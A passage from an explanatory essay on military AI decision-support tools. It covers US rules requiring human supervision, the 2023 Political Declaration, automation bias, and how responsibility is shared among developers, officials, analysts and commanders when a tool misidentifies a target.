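The directive also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June, is more specific. Its sections on autonomous weapons and military AI would require each system to let people supervise it, give them adequate data, and let them intervene or shut it down. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against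 enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Negotiations between the House and Senate may have changed these proposals. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December.

In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which dozens of countries have endorsed. It covers decision-support tools as well as weapons. It calls for training so that both the operators who use military AI and the commanders who approve its use understand its abilities and limits well enough to make sound judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias.

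But the declaration is voluntary, and it lets each government decide how much understanding is enough. A 2025 UN text that also addresses automation bias is not binding either. In the United States, training still lags far behind access to the tools.

### Who is responsible for a decision

Officials often answer concerns about these tools by pointing to the person who approves the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, in *Beyond Targeting*). This could mean that someone will always be accountable for the decision or that this person will be able to make it well, but human approval ensures only that someone is accountable.

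Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. In her account, people and machines share the ability to make choices and act, and earlier human choices, including how to design the software and label its data, have already shaped the machine's part. Focusing on the final approval draws attention away from those earlier choices. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly argue that decision-support tools frame a decision before anyone formally authorises force.

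Suppose the staff strike the pipe truck and kill the driver. The developers had never tested the detector under trees. An official approved an update without telling the unit, and the commander set no limit on using the detector at dusk. The analyst had doubts but did not write them down. The officer who made the final decision to strike had two minutes and a slide that read "launcher, confirmed", and probably had the least chance of finding the mistake.

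A good reply to Bode's view is that if responsibility is spread over enough people, each can blame the others, and the driver's family may find that nobody answers for the death. Military command avoids this by holding commanders responsible for much that they did not do themselves. A commander chooses how fast the staff must work, which tools they use and whether anyone checks the results, and can fairly be held responsible for those choices without having looked at the picture of the truck.

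The two positions are compatible if each person answers for the decisions that were really theirs. The developers would answer for what they tested and disclosed, the official for the update, the analyst for the unrecorded doubt, and the commander for the limits and the pace as well as the strike. This makes it harder to put all the blame on the final approver, though it does not excuse that person, who could have asked what "confirmed" meant. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, although the Army's training and the system's automatic mode had also contributed.

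The accountability section of Trump's memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for meeting obligations on free speech, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, mainly those of American citizens. It does not say who should answer when a tool misidentifies a truck abroad. The laws of war and military discipline still apply, but investigators can apply them fairly only if they can find out what each person knew. To do so, they would need the test results, the notice of the update, the commander's limits and the reasons users gave at the time.
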